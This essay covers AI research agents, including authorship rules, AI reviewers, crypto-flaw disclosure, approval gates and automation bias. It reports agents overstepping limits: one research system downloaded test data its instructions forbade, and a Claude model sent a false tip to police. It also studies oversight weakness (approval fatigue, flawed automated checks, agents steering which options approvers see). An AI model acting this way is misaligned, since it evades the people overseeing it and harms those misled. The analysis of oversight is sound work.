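In the best-known test of whether AI can write a publishable paper, the developers of the AI Scientist submitted three papers it had written to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was about methods that had worked less well than hoped. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and that the organisers would very likely have accepted it.

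The bar was fairly low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three average papers each had an independent 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time:

1 − 0.3^3 = 0.973

On average, the workshop would accept about two of three ordinary submissions, so the AI Scientist did somewhat worse. Its developers also reviewed the papers and thought that one met the workshop's standard but none met the main conference's.

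Nobody edited the papers, but people decided which ones to submit and what would happen to them. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier account of the same experiment, describes what the developers did:

- They gave the system the workshop's theme, and it produced about 20 ideas. They then asked for more practical topics, such as agriculture and public health, and got about 20 more.
- They chose three of these ideas, ran each one several times, and read the finished papers to pick the best version of each.
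- They got permission from the conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers, and approval from a university ethics board. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones, and could decline to review them.
- They arranged in advance to withdraw any paper the workshop accepted, because scientists hadn't yet agreed on rules for publishing such work.

The developers compare their selection to a professor deciding which student's work is ready to submit. They say it affected only the cost, since the system would have produced the same papers anyway. The selection didn't change the text, but choosing which papers to send out is a decision about quality. In *ScientistOne* (2026), which describes a newer system, an automated reviewer scored three attempts at the same task 1, 3 and 8 out of 10, so the quality of a submission would depend heavily on which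 attempt someone chose.

The workshop's approval is also weaker evidence of the paper's quality than it seems. When the developers checked the paper's code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training data and the test data, so a model could have passed much of the test from memory. No reviewer seems to have noticed this. The paper also gave the impression that its method acted on the network's hidden states, which are its internal memory, when it acted on the representation of the input. One reviewer believed this and scored the paper 7. Another scored it 6 and reported a confidence level that means the reviewer quite likely misunderstood central parts.

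Reviewers miss faults in people's papers as well as in AI-generated ones. A group therefore can't rely on a journal or conference to find out whether its agent's work is sound, and has to check the work itself before submitting it.

### An AI reviewer with the opposite faults

The developers of the AI Scientist also built an AI reviewer and tested it on ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent for the model to have seen the decisions. They compared its results with those of an experiment at another conference, where two human committees independently reviewed the same papers. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones, was 66% for both the AI reviewer and the human committees, but their mistakes were very different.

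| Mistake | Human committee | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a paper that the official decision rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Rejecting a paper that the official decision accepted | 52% | 17% |

At these rates, if a conference would accept 32 of 100 papers and reject 68, the AI reviewer would let through about 35 of the 68, and a human committee about 12. The comparison is rough because the papers came from different conferences, and the AI reviewer used a 2025 model that is now out of date.

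For a group deciding whether its own work is ready, publishing a bad paper is usually a worse mistake than holding back a good one. A hospital that holds back a good paper can submit it next month, but if it publishes a bad one, doctors may act on it before anyone retracts it. An AI reviewer is useful for listing possible faults, but its overall verdict is less useful until someone has checked whether it tends to pass bad papers or reject good ones.

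This may change soon. An automated reviewer accepted six of the newer system's 15 papers and none of the AI Scientist's 15, and *ScientistOne* attributes the remaining weakness to unsound research rather than poor writing. One typical fault was a claim that contradicted the paper's own results, such as a "sub-millisecond" delay when the table gave 7.9 milliseconds. Software can catch contradictions like this. But even with a perfect reviewer, people would have to decide how strict it should be, because being stricter delays good treatments and being more lenient lets bad ones through.

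### Why journals don't accept AI authors

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, several papers named it as a co-author, and journals quickly objected. By February 2023, COPE (2023), a body that advises journals on publication ethics, had declared that AI tools can't be authors. It reasoned that an AI can't take responsibility for a paper and, because it isn't a legal entity, can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright.

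Medical journals have the most detailed rules. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, an author must do all of these:

1. Contribute substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. Draft the paper or review it critically.
3. Approve the final version.
4. Agree to be accountable for the whole work, which means making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

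An agent can clearly do the first two. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) excludes AI authors because AI cannot be held accountable for the work. The committee expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026), and *Use of AI by Authors* warns that journals may treat hiding the use of AI as misconduct.

The big publishers agree. Springer Nature's *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* calls human accountability "non-transferable" and sorts uses of AI by colour. Polishing language is green. Cleaning data and recommending a statistical test are amber, which means people must oversee and disclose them. Presenting an AI's conclusions as a person's own is red.

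Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* adds that authors must be able to approve the final version and agree to its submission. So an agent may submit the paper, but people must make the decision to submit it. Elsevier updated this policy in August, and Zhang (2026) explains in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* that authors who use AI in the research itself have to describe that use in the methods section in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

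Under these rules, the hospital's agent could clean the records, suggest a model and help with the draft, as long as people checked its work and disclosed it in the paper.

The fullest recent defence of the rules is *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, by David Resnik, Mohammad Hosseini and Robert Pennock. They distinguish causing something from being morally responsible for it. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop, the child caused the damage, but the parent who should have been watching is responsible. They compare a research agent to the child. The agent can cause a false result, but in their view it doesn't understand its duties and has no motive of its own to fulfil them. For the same reason it can't consent to publication, which many journals require of authors.

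This argument depends partly on what AI is like now. Resnik and colleagues say that AI might one day become a moral agent, and that some philosophers already use a less demanding standard for moral agency. They admit the question is controversial.

COPE's point about legal status is less secure, because a legislature could change the law. Resnik and colleagues expect companies to push for such a change, since it might let them shift liability onto their agents. But they argue that what is legal isn't always ethical, and they note that American corporations have had legal rights for over 130 years and still can't be inventors on a patent.

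People need to be able to question someone who has something to lose, whichever theory of moral agency is right. A university can dismiss a professor, but dismissing one copy of a model does nothing to the other copies. If someone found a way to make an AI answerable, the rule would need reconsidering.

### A paper with nobody to sign it

The rules work well when people do a fair amount of the research. But suppose the agent thought of the question, designed the study, ran it and wrote it up, and the professor read the draft and liked it. The professor can approve the paper and promise to answer for it, but hasn't contributed substantially to the work. Under the medical editors' rules, general supervision alone doesn't make someone an author. The agent contributed but can't be accountable, so strictly speaking the paper has no authors.

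Some critics would name the agent and thank the professor in the acknowledgements. Resnik and colleagues want the professor to do more, preferably from the beginning. Someone who joins late could still audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce an experiment. This works well for a professor who is merely busy, but not for one who couldn't have done the work and can't check it.

In one version of this problem, the professor can't follow the statistics but the statistician can, which is already normal. A working group of editors and scholars, whose recommendations appear in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Scholars Focus on Credit, Accountability, and Transparency in Scientific Authorship Guidelines* (2026), accepts that not everyone on a large team can answer for everything. The group wants at least some authors to make sure that questions about any part of the work are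 properly investigated, including parts they had no hand in. Someone who signs on these terms promises an investigation but doesn't need the expertise to carry it out.

The case is harder if the agent used a method that nobody in the group understands. The professor can still sign, and the university can still punish the professor if the result is wrong. But accountability also means explaining and defending the work, which the professor can't do, so the journal would have nobody to answer its questions about the method.

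The law may not clearly cover this case. American rules allow a finding of research misconduct when someone acted recklessly, even if they didn't mean to deceive. Resnik and colleagues think using AI to do research without reviewing its output would count as reckless. A professor who reads every page but can't follow it has, in a sense, reviewed the output. Resnik and colleagues say universities need guidance on how to tell negligence from recklessness.

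A group can deal with most of this before submitting by writing, beside each main claim in the paper, the name of someone who could investigate a challenge to it. For the hospital, this might be the statistician for the exclusions, a ward manager for the supply dates and the professor for the conclusion. If a claim has no name beside it, the group can find someone, drop the claim, or tell readers that nobody can yet explain it. This takes perhaps an hour, and it would also show the professor what they are promising by signing.

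The working group's researchers looked at the authorship guidelines of nearly 150 leading American research universities in 2024 and found that only 42% explicitly linked credit to accountability.

Resnik and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a tracking number, like the serial number on a microscope. If one agent turned out to make a particular mistake, other groups could find the papers it had worked on. The number wouldn't make the agent an author. The number would also have to identify the agent's version, because developers keep changing their models.

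In *Agentic research is oxymoronic*, Hogg (2026) doubts that agents belong in research at all, because they remove human interpretation and will make scientists distrust the literature. The worry about distrust is reasonable if signing a paper no longer means that anyone has understood the work. It is less convincing when a paper's authors can defend every claim, even if an agent ran the code.

### A conference that required AI authors

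In October 2025, an online conference called Agents4Science tried the opposite rule. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes it as the first venue to require AI authorship instead of just allowing it. An AI had to be the first author and to have contributed substantially to the planning, research and writing, though people could be co-authors.

The Agents4Science conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete, according to the organisers' report, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). Three AI reviewers read each of the other 253. A programme committee then considered reviews by AI and by people, and accepted 48 papers, about 19% of those reviewed. Authors also had to report on a checklist how much the AI had done at each stage.

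People still made the final decisions and answered questions. The committee chose the papers, and human co-authors presented 14 of them and talked about working with agents. *The Denario project* (2025) counts only five of the 48 accepted papers as fully AI-generated. So the conference showed that an AI can be credited as first author, but not that it can do the rest of an author's job. If someone had alleged that a paper contained invented data, the organisers would have had to write to a person.

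The Agents4Science experiment supports openness about AI use. Authors who let an agent do most of the work had a reason to report it there, whereas at an ordinary journal they have a reason to play it down. The checklist could encourage the same openness without listing an AI as an author, and journals could adopt it.

A later conference also left acceptance to people. *AiraXiv* (2026) reports that the first International Conference on AI Scientists received 114 final submissions, 82 of them AI-generated, and accepted 42. Three AI reviewers assessed each submission, and a human expert made the final decision.

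### Correct results that nobody understands

A signatory may face the opposite problem, a result that is certainly correct but nobody can explain. Many of OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 can raise this problem because they came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Heidari and Mohseni want papers to show which findings are only verified and which are also understood. A verified finding is one whose correctness someone has checked by accepted methods, such as replication or a formal proof. An understood finding is a verified finding that people can also explain, defend and contest. They propose four rules:

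- A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any person can explain why it holds.
- An argument that relies on a result nobody understands says so.
- Funders pay for the work of explaining such results, and institutions give researchers credit for it.
- This work starts with results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, results that many others depend on, and results that affect which goals people should pursue.

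The second rule matters more than it may seem to. Suppose that nobody understands 20% of the results in a field, and that a typical paper relies on five earlier results chosen independently. The chance that it relies on at least one that nobody understands is

1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67

Two-thirds of new papers would then rest partly on something no one could explain, and without labels their readers wouldn't know.

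Mathematicians have argued before about whether a proof that relies on a computer counts as a proof. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Heidari and Mohseni say that mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand the program. An AI's proof may come without a strategy that anyone understands.

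Even with a perfect proof checker, people still need to check the theorem's statement, because the checker only verifies the theorem as someone wrote it down. If mathematicians want a result about all whole numbers and the formal version covers only the positive ones, the checker will accept a proof of the wrong theorem. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) warns that formal proofs are very sensitive to how people state the theorem, and that checking the statement often takes a human expert. A mathematician who can't follow a thousand pages of proof may still be able to check one page of definitions and honestly sign for those definitions.

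The labels have some practical problems. Journals would have to update them when somebody explains a result, perhaps years later. It is also unclear how many people have to understand a result, and how well, for it to count as understood. But unlike most declarations about AI, the labels are easy to test, because anyone can ask an author to explain a proof.

Labels would help outside mathematics too. If nobody knows why the hospital's drug shortens stays, a label would warn doctors that nobody can predict which patients it won't help.

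### Credit for the work underneath

Understanding also affects who gets credit. In late October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind it, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues set out in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026).

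The AI Scientist made a much smaller mistake of the same kind. Its accepted paper used the LSTM, a standard type of neural network, but cited general textbooks instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it.

A proof checker can't detect missing credit, because a proof is just as valid without it. Agents are very good at searching for earlier work, and a group should ask one to do it. Deciding how much a result owes to each earlier paper is harder. It depends on what mathematicians think deserves credit, and somebody has to answer the people who feel left out. ICMJE's rules make human authors responsible for attribution even when an AI wrote the text.

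Heidari and Mohseni suggest splitting a paper's references into core ones, which its authors have studied properly, and skimmed ones, which they have only looked at. This would make someone read the work that the argument depends on. But if the people publishing a proof don't understand it, they can't say with much confidence which work it depends on. People who have spent years on the problem are the most likely to know, and also the most likely to deserve the credit.

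A laboratory could therefore show a major result to a few of those specialists before announcing it. If it doesn't want to wait, it can publish the proof with a note that the credits are provisional and correct them later. A correction is less satisfactory, because newspapers will already have reported who solved the problem.

### Telling the government before the public

Some correct and well-explained results could still do harm if published. Anthropic has handled two similar discoveries differently. It published one in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes weaknesses that Anthropic's researchers found with an AI in two cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep data private. The findings didn't affect any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

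In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

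The public learned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had found encryption flaws, but not which algorithms have them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies won't publish their methods. They have also restricted access to the findings, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

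Even this limited disclosure went badly at first. Three days earlier, three federal bodies had said there was no immediate and widespread threat. That same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. People who can't see the evidence have only the wording to go on, so officials and companies should agree on the wording before anyone speaks.

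According to Digg, The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. This request went well beyond publication to whether the companies should look for weaknesses at all. The joint statement announced no pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she said that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies similarly noted that American laboratories aren't the only ones.

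A rough calculation supports her. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that someone hostile finds the same weakness independently. Over a year the chance is

1 − 0.95^12 = 0.46

A pause at two American companies wouldn't reduce that figure unless the attackers were learning from them. Defenders would also find fewer weaknesses early. Nobody knows the true monthly chance, but it's probably rising as more laboratories build strong models.

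The same calculation is a reason to keep the methods secret for a while and to use that time well, because publishing them would immediately raise the chance to nearly 100%. Both companies had planned to move to the newer standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Announcing that a weakness exists gives other organisations a reason to move sooner too, though it also shows attackers that the weakness is worth looking for.

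Goldwasser's position is therefore better, but only if the secrecy ends. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. If outside researchers never see how the new attacks work, they can't learn from those attacks when they design the next system.

### Who should be able to hold a finding back?

An AI shouldn't decide alone whether to withhold research, even if it predicts the damage from publishing better than anyone. Secrecy protects some people but denies others information, and the people denied it need someone they can challenge. But it isn't obvious which people should decide.

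The company that made the discovery understands it best and can act quickly. But it also has an interest in looking powerful or avoiding blame, and nobody outside the company chose its managers. The US government has a better claim to speak for the public, but only the American public, and people everywhere use the same cryptography. The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so a weakness that nobody else knows about could be useful to it.

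Independent cryptographers can judge how serious a weakness is and how long a replacement will take. But they have no special right to decide how much risk the public should bear, and every extra person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. The Rupture Brief expresses concern that knowledge of where the internet's security fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. That is a fair complaint about December's arrangement, even if everyone involved behaved well.

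Dividing the decision into two parts would help. A few outside cryptographers, sworn to secrecy, could first confirm the finding and estimate how urgent it is. This work depends on technical skill, and AI may help more with it each year. A small group of named people from the company, the government and the bodies that set cryptographic standards could then decide what to release and to whom. At least some of them should come from outside the United States. The group should set a date by which it must either publish or justify further delay, and it should record its reasons so that others can judge them later.

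Software companies often get about 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. That would be too short for a flaw in the mathematics behind the internet's security, which takes years to replace. A date that the group can extend is still better than none, because without one the secret lasts for as long as it suits the people who hold it.

Most research groups will never face anything like this, but the hospital could face a smaller version. Suppose the agent finds a 60% chance that the drug reacts badly with a common painkiller, well above the 10% threshold the hospital set for acting. Waiting eight months for a journal to publish the finding would be indefensible. The professor should warn the hospital's doctors and the regulator that day, and publish the full analysis once the group has checked it.

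The agent should warn the group at once, but it shouldn't email the doctors itself, because a false warning could lead patients to stop taking a medicine they need. Any message an agent sends outside the organisation is a publication. Anthropic found this after a Claude model sent a false tip in July 2026 to a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders. Fortune reported the incident in October.

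## Assigning authority and keeping human approval real

A rule that only the professor may send results outside the hospital won't stop an agent that has an email account and hasn't been told the rule. Small groups usually agree in conversation on who may decide what. Once agents do much of the work, it is safer to write this down, which also lets the group check later whether the people named are really making the decisions.

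### Writing the allocation down

Zheng and colleagues offer a structure for this in their 9A Framework, named after nine concepts that begin with A. Three are relevant here: activity, actor and authority. For each activity in a project, the group records who does it and who has authority over the related decisions. Changing these rules is also an action, so someone needs authority over that too. The framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that groups using it do better research.

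A group could fill in the form in four steps:

1. List the activities, splitting any that contain a decision that could change the conclusion. "Analyse the data" is too coarse, because it hides the exclusions.
2. Write down who does each one.
3. Write down who may propose, approve, redirect and stop.
4. Write down who may change the list.

Suppose the hospital's group consists of the professor, the statistician, a research nurse and several copies of an agent. Its map might look like this:

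| Activity | Who does it | May propose | Approves | May redirect | May stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question and the outcome | Professor, after talking to patients | Anyone, including the agent | Professor | Professor | Professor |
| Copying patients' records | Agent | Statistician | Hospital's data office | Statistician | Anyone, including the agent |
| Excluding patients | Agent drafts a list; nurse reads the notes | Agent, nurse, statistician | Statistician, before seeing results | Statistician | Anyone, including the agent |
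| Choosing the model and tests | Statistician and agent | Statistician, agent | Professor and statistician, before seeing results | Statistician | Anyone, including the agent |
| Writing code and drawing charts | Agent | Agent | Agent | Statistician | Anyone, including the agent |
| Deciding what the result means | Professor and statistician | Anyone, including the agent | Professor | Professor | Professor |
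| Sending anything outside the group | Professor | Anyone, including the agent | Professor, if the statistician agrees | Professor | Anyone, including the agent |
| Setting how many agents run | Statistician | Professor, statistician | Statistician, who has to check their work | Statistician | Anyone, including the agent |
| Changing this map | Statistician | Anyone, including the agent | Professor and statistician together | Professor | Professor or statistician |

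Nearly everyone may stop the work, because stopping a study of old records loses a day, while letting a bad run continue can waste weeks. In a trial with patients already taking the drug, stopping would be a serious decision, so the last column would be different. The map also shows that the agent approves its own code, which is a real delegation of authority.

The last row keeps the rest of the map from changing without discussion. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how easily that happens. The company's coding agent used to ask permission before each command. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users had written a standing permission to make it ask less often. Many of those permissions were so broad that the agent could run almost any command.

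The group should also build the map into its software where it can. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that downloaded the test data it was supposed to predict, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers went back to an earlier saved state, blocked the web addresses and reran the later rounds.

### Where to put the gates

An approval gate is a point at which work stops until an authorised person accepts, rejects or redirects it. Zheng and colleagues suggest delegating routine, reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorisation for costly, risky or irreversible ones. A rough sum can help to tell them apart. A gate is worth having when

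chance of a mistake × chance the approver notices it × cost of undoing it later > cost of checking

Say 2% of the agent's charts are wrong, the approver would notice half of these, and redrawing one takes ten minutes. Checking each chart then saves an average of six seconds, so the charts don't need a gate. But if 10% of exclusion lists contain a serious mistake, the statistician would notice half of them, and correcting a published paper takes 240 hours of work, then checking the list saves 12 hours on average:

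0.10 × 0.50 × 240 = 12

Checking takes an afternoon, or about four hours, so this gate is worth having.

Decisions that could cause irreversible harm need human approval, regardless of how the hours add up. The hospital can't recall records once they leave, or undo the effects of a false warning once doctors have acted on it. It would therefore require approval for the research question, access to the records, the analysis plan with its exclusions, and anything that leaves the group. Between these approvals, the agent works alone and keeps a log.

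### Two gates for an economics paper

*HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for economics research in which people make only two decisions. A person first chooses the question from a list. Agents then run the analysis and write, review and revise the paper, and a person decides whether to publish it. The system implements something very close to the usual proposal for dividing research between people and AI.

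Of 14 runs on three datasets, 12 finished without any other help. A run took 20 to 25 minutes and cost about a dollar. Letting the agents inspect the data before suggesting questions raised the share of feasible questions from 41% to 87%.

The problem is that the agents also make decisions between the gates. In one run, on education and work among rural women in China, they cut the data from 57,203 observations to 19,466. Part of that cut follows from studying only rural women, but no one had to approve the rest at either gate. In two other runs the estimation broke down, and the system stopped so that the researcher could change which cases to include. The design therefore involved a person in choosing the cases only when the software failed.

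The second gate is also weaker than it looks. Before a person sees the paper, a reviewing agent has scored it and asked for improvements. The average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10 over the revisions, but the same model does the writing and the reviewing, which Zhu and Wang acknowledge makes the evaluation partly circular. An economist who sees a 6.3 may check the paper less carefully than they should.

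Speed adds to the problem because the system, at 24 minutes a run, could finish 20 papers in an eight-hour day, while an economist who spent two hours on each could read only four. Zhu and Wang warn that someone could test many questions and report only the one that worked. The system logs every question it suggests, so a reader could find out, but logging the questions doesn't correct the statistics for multiple testing.

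The hospital's map would add a gate at the analysis plan. The run would then have to wait for the economist, perhaps until the next morning, so it could no longer produce a paper in 25 minutes. That delay is reasonable when the conclusion could depend on who is in the sample.

Google's Co-Scientist places human approval at a different point. As Zheng and colleagues interpret it, a scientist chooses which of the system's hypotheses to test in experiments, which is roughly when mistakes start to cost substantial money.

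### Why approvers stop noticing

The calculation for the exclusion list assumed that the statistician would notice half of the mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, can make the true share much lower.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists thought an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

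The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that no real AI was involved, so the figures describe how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI and can't be applied directly to practice. A smaller study from 2026 used a commercial tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers judged the same cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. They caught 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when reading without it, and 39% when reading with it. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

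The same readers did get better at dismissing false alarms. When the AI marked something suspicious in a healthy breast, they correctly cleared the patient 39% of the time, compared with 21% without AI. It seems they could reject a false alarm but became less careful when the AI marked nothing. If that holds for research, the statistician will cope fairly well with an agent that raises silly objections to the data, and the greater danger is an agent that reports no problems.

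In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with only nine readers, false AI findings strongly swayed the inexperienced readers but did not sway the very experienced ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so a research group shouldn't be expected to match the radiologists' numbers.

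The evidence is mixed on whether making people decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which it did, but the experiment in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* found little benefit. Radiologists who saw the AI's wrong advice first followed it in 36.1% of cases, while those who made their own reading first changed a correct answer to match the AI in 33.9%. Deciding first does leave a record of what the person thought, so the group can count how often the agent changes their mind.

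Explanations have mixed results too. *Trusting the Tool* says that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. AuntMinnieEurope reports that heatmaps, which show the part of the scan behind the AI's answer, cut both rates to about 17%, perhaps because a radiologist can easily check the highlighted spot. For the hospital, the equivalent is showing the relevant page of the patient's notes beside each proposed exclusion. A fluent paragraph on why the exclusion is reasonable would probably do more harm than good.

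The evidence closest to research agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. Users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

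An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. It missed only six that a person had caught, so using both would have raised the total only to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to want this result, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But the gap between the check and the testers is so large that neither point probably explains all of it.

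If the statistician notices 14% of mistakes instead of half, checking the exclusion list takes four hours and saves about three on average. The gate no longer saves time overall, although it looks the same on the map.

### Choosing what the approver sees

An approver can pay close attention and still have little control over a decision. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power includes keeping matters from coming up for decision. Zheng and colleagues cite them in arguing that, in research, whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives reach the approver can shape the decision without any right to approve it.

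Suppose the agent offers the statistician three exclusion rules, and all three drop the forty patients with odd discharge dates. The statistician has full authority to choose, but the deaths disappear from the analysis under any of the rules. A milder version of this happened in the Chinese study, where the agents proposed and scored eight questions and the researcher picked the top-ranked one. That question may well have been the best, but a researcher who always picks the top-ranked option has delegated the choice to the agents.

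Zheng and colleagues set conditions for real approval. The person must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely overrule the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Otherwise the gate risks becoming "ceremonial". A few habits would help the hospital to meet these conditions:

- The statistician writes down one option of their own before seeing the agent's list.
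- The agent reports what it considered and discarded.
- A second agent, preferably from another company, makes the best case against the recommendation.

These habits take time, and they reduce the agent's influence without eliminating it, because the agent still chooses what to say about the options it discarded. The best protection is to read some of the raw records, as the nurse does on the map.

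### Who takes the blame

If an approved exclusion turns out to have hidden deaths, the hospital will look for the person who approved it. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest person may take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation that chose it.

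This is a problem for anyone who keeps a decision with people for accountability. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) say in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a responsible person who can't check a claim "provides a signature rather than a safeguard". Naming the statistician as the responsible person satisfies the rule, but if they had 72 seconds for each approval, punishing them won't prevent the next mistake.

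Whoever sets a workload should share the blame if it is impossible to handle. That is why the hospital's map lets the statistician decide how many agents run. If the professor insists on more agents, the map has to be changed to record that decision as the professor's.

### Five hundred results a week

The workload gets out of hand quickly. Twenty agents that each produce five results per working day make

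20 × 5 × 5 = 500

results a week. At 20 minutes each, reading them takes 167 hours. A reviewer with ten hours a week can read 30, or 6% of them. Reading everything would take four people working full time and part of a fifth.

Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into this problem when they gave groups of ordinary coding agents broad topics in optimisation and physical science, supplied no scientific ideas, and told them to keep going. Within weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month, the agents produced material for 45 papers and eight experimental programmes. At three days each, checking all of this would take about 160 working days. The researchers found no major error in the part they had checked, but they had not yet checked most of it.

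Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 researchers in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) says that people should critically read everything, but that this is hardly feasible.

Anthropic has run into the same limit with its own code. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review became a new bottleneck. The company explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. If checking takes a share r of a project's time, and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

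1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

If checking takes 20% of a project's original time and agents do the rest eight times faster, the whole project goes 3.3 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than five times faster. A group under pressure will be tempted to shorten the checking, since nothing else is left to shorten.

There are several ways to fit the 500 results into ten hours. In the calculations below, 25 of the 500 are wrong, and an automated check flags 89% of the wrong results and 5% of the correct ones.

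| Arrangement | What people read | Hours a week | What the group gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 500 results | 167 | Most of the benefit of having agents |
| Read a random sample | 30 results | 10 | Any chance of correcting mistakes in the other 470 |
| Check automatically, then read whatever the check flags | About 46 results | 15 | The mistakes the check misses, about three a week |
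| Have five weightier gates | Five decisions, two hours each | 10 | Sight of the individual results |
| Run one agent | 25 results | 8 | 95% of the output |

Sampling measures how well the agents work, but it corrects few of their mistakes. On average, a sample of 30 results will include one or two of the 25 mistakes, and the others go through. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in the sample, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, even assuming the reviewer notices every mistake. In the trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts. If the reviewer notices only a third of mistakes and finds none in the sample, the true error rate could be nearly 30%.

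False alarms determine how much work automated checks create for people. The auditor that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested caught 78% of faulty projects but also flagged 30% of sound ones. A similar auditor would send about 162 results a week to a person, who would need 54 hours to read them. To keep the reading to ten hours, a check that catches 89% of faulty results would have to flag fewer than 2% of sound ones.

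Adding AI reviewers helps less than one might expect because similar models make similar mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine model judges that was equivalent to about two independent votes. If each judge misses a fifth of errors, nine independent judges would all miss the same error about once in two million cases, while two would both miss it in 4% of cases. Using models from different companies should only partly reduce this problem.

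An automated check can be wrong. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents reported a certified lower bound, a value that the best answer can't fall below, for 269 of 289 standard optimisation problems. Another agent then found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps, and only 188 of the bounds passed a recheck. A check also depends on how much of the work the checker can see. When Queen and colleagues planted false claims in their system's reports, an AI auditor found nearly all of them if it could search the full record of the work, but did far worse with the report alone.

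Having fewer approval gates, each for a more important decision, suits the way people behave. Anthropic's users refused 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Plans may simply be easier to disagree with, but people do seem to think harder about them. The drawback is that the approver relies on a summary and doesn't read the underlying details.

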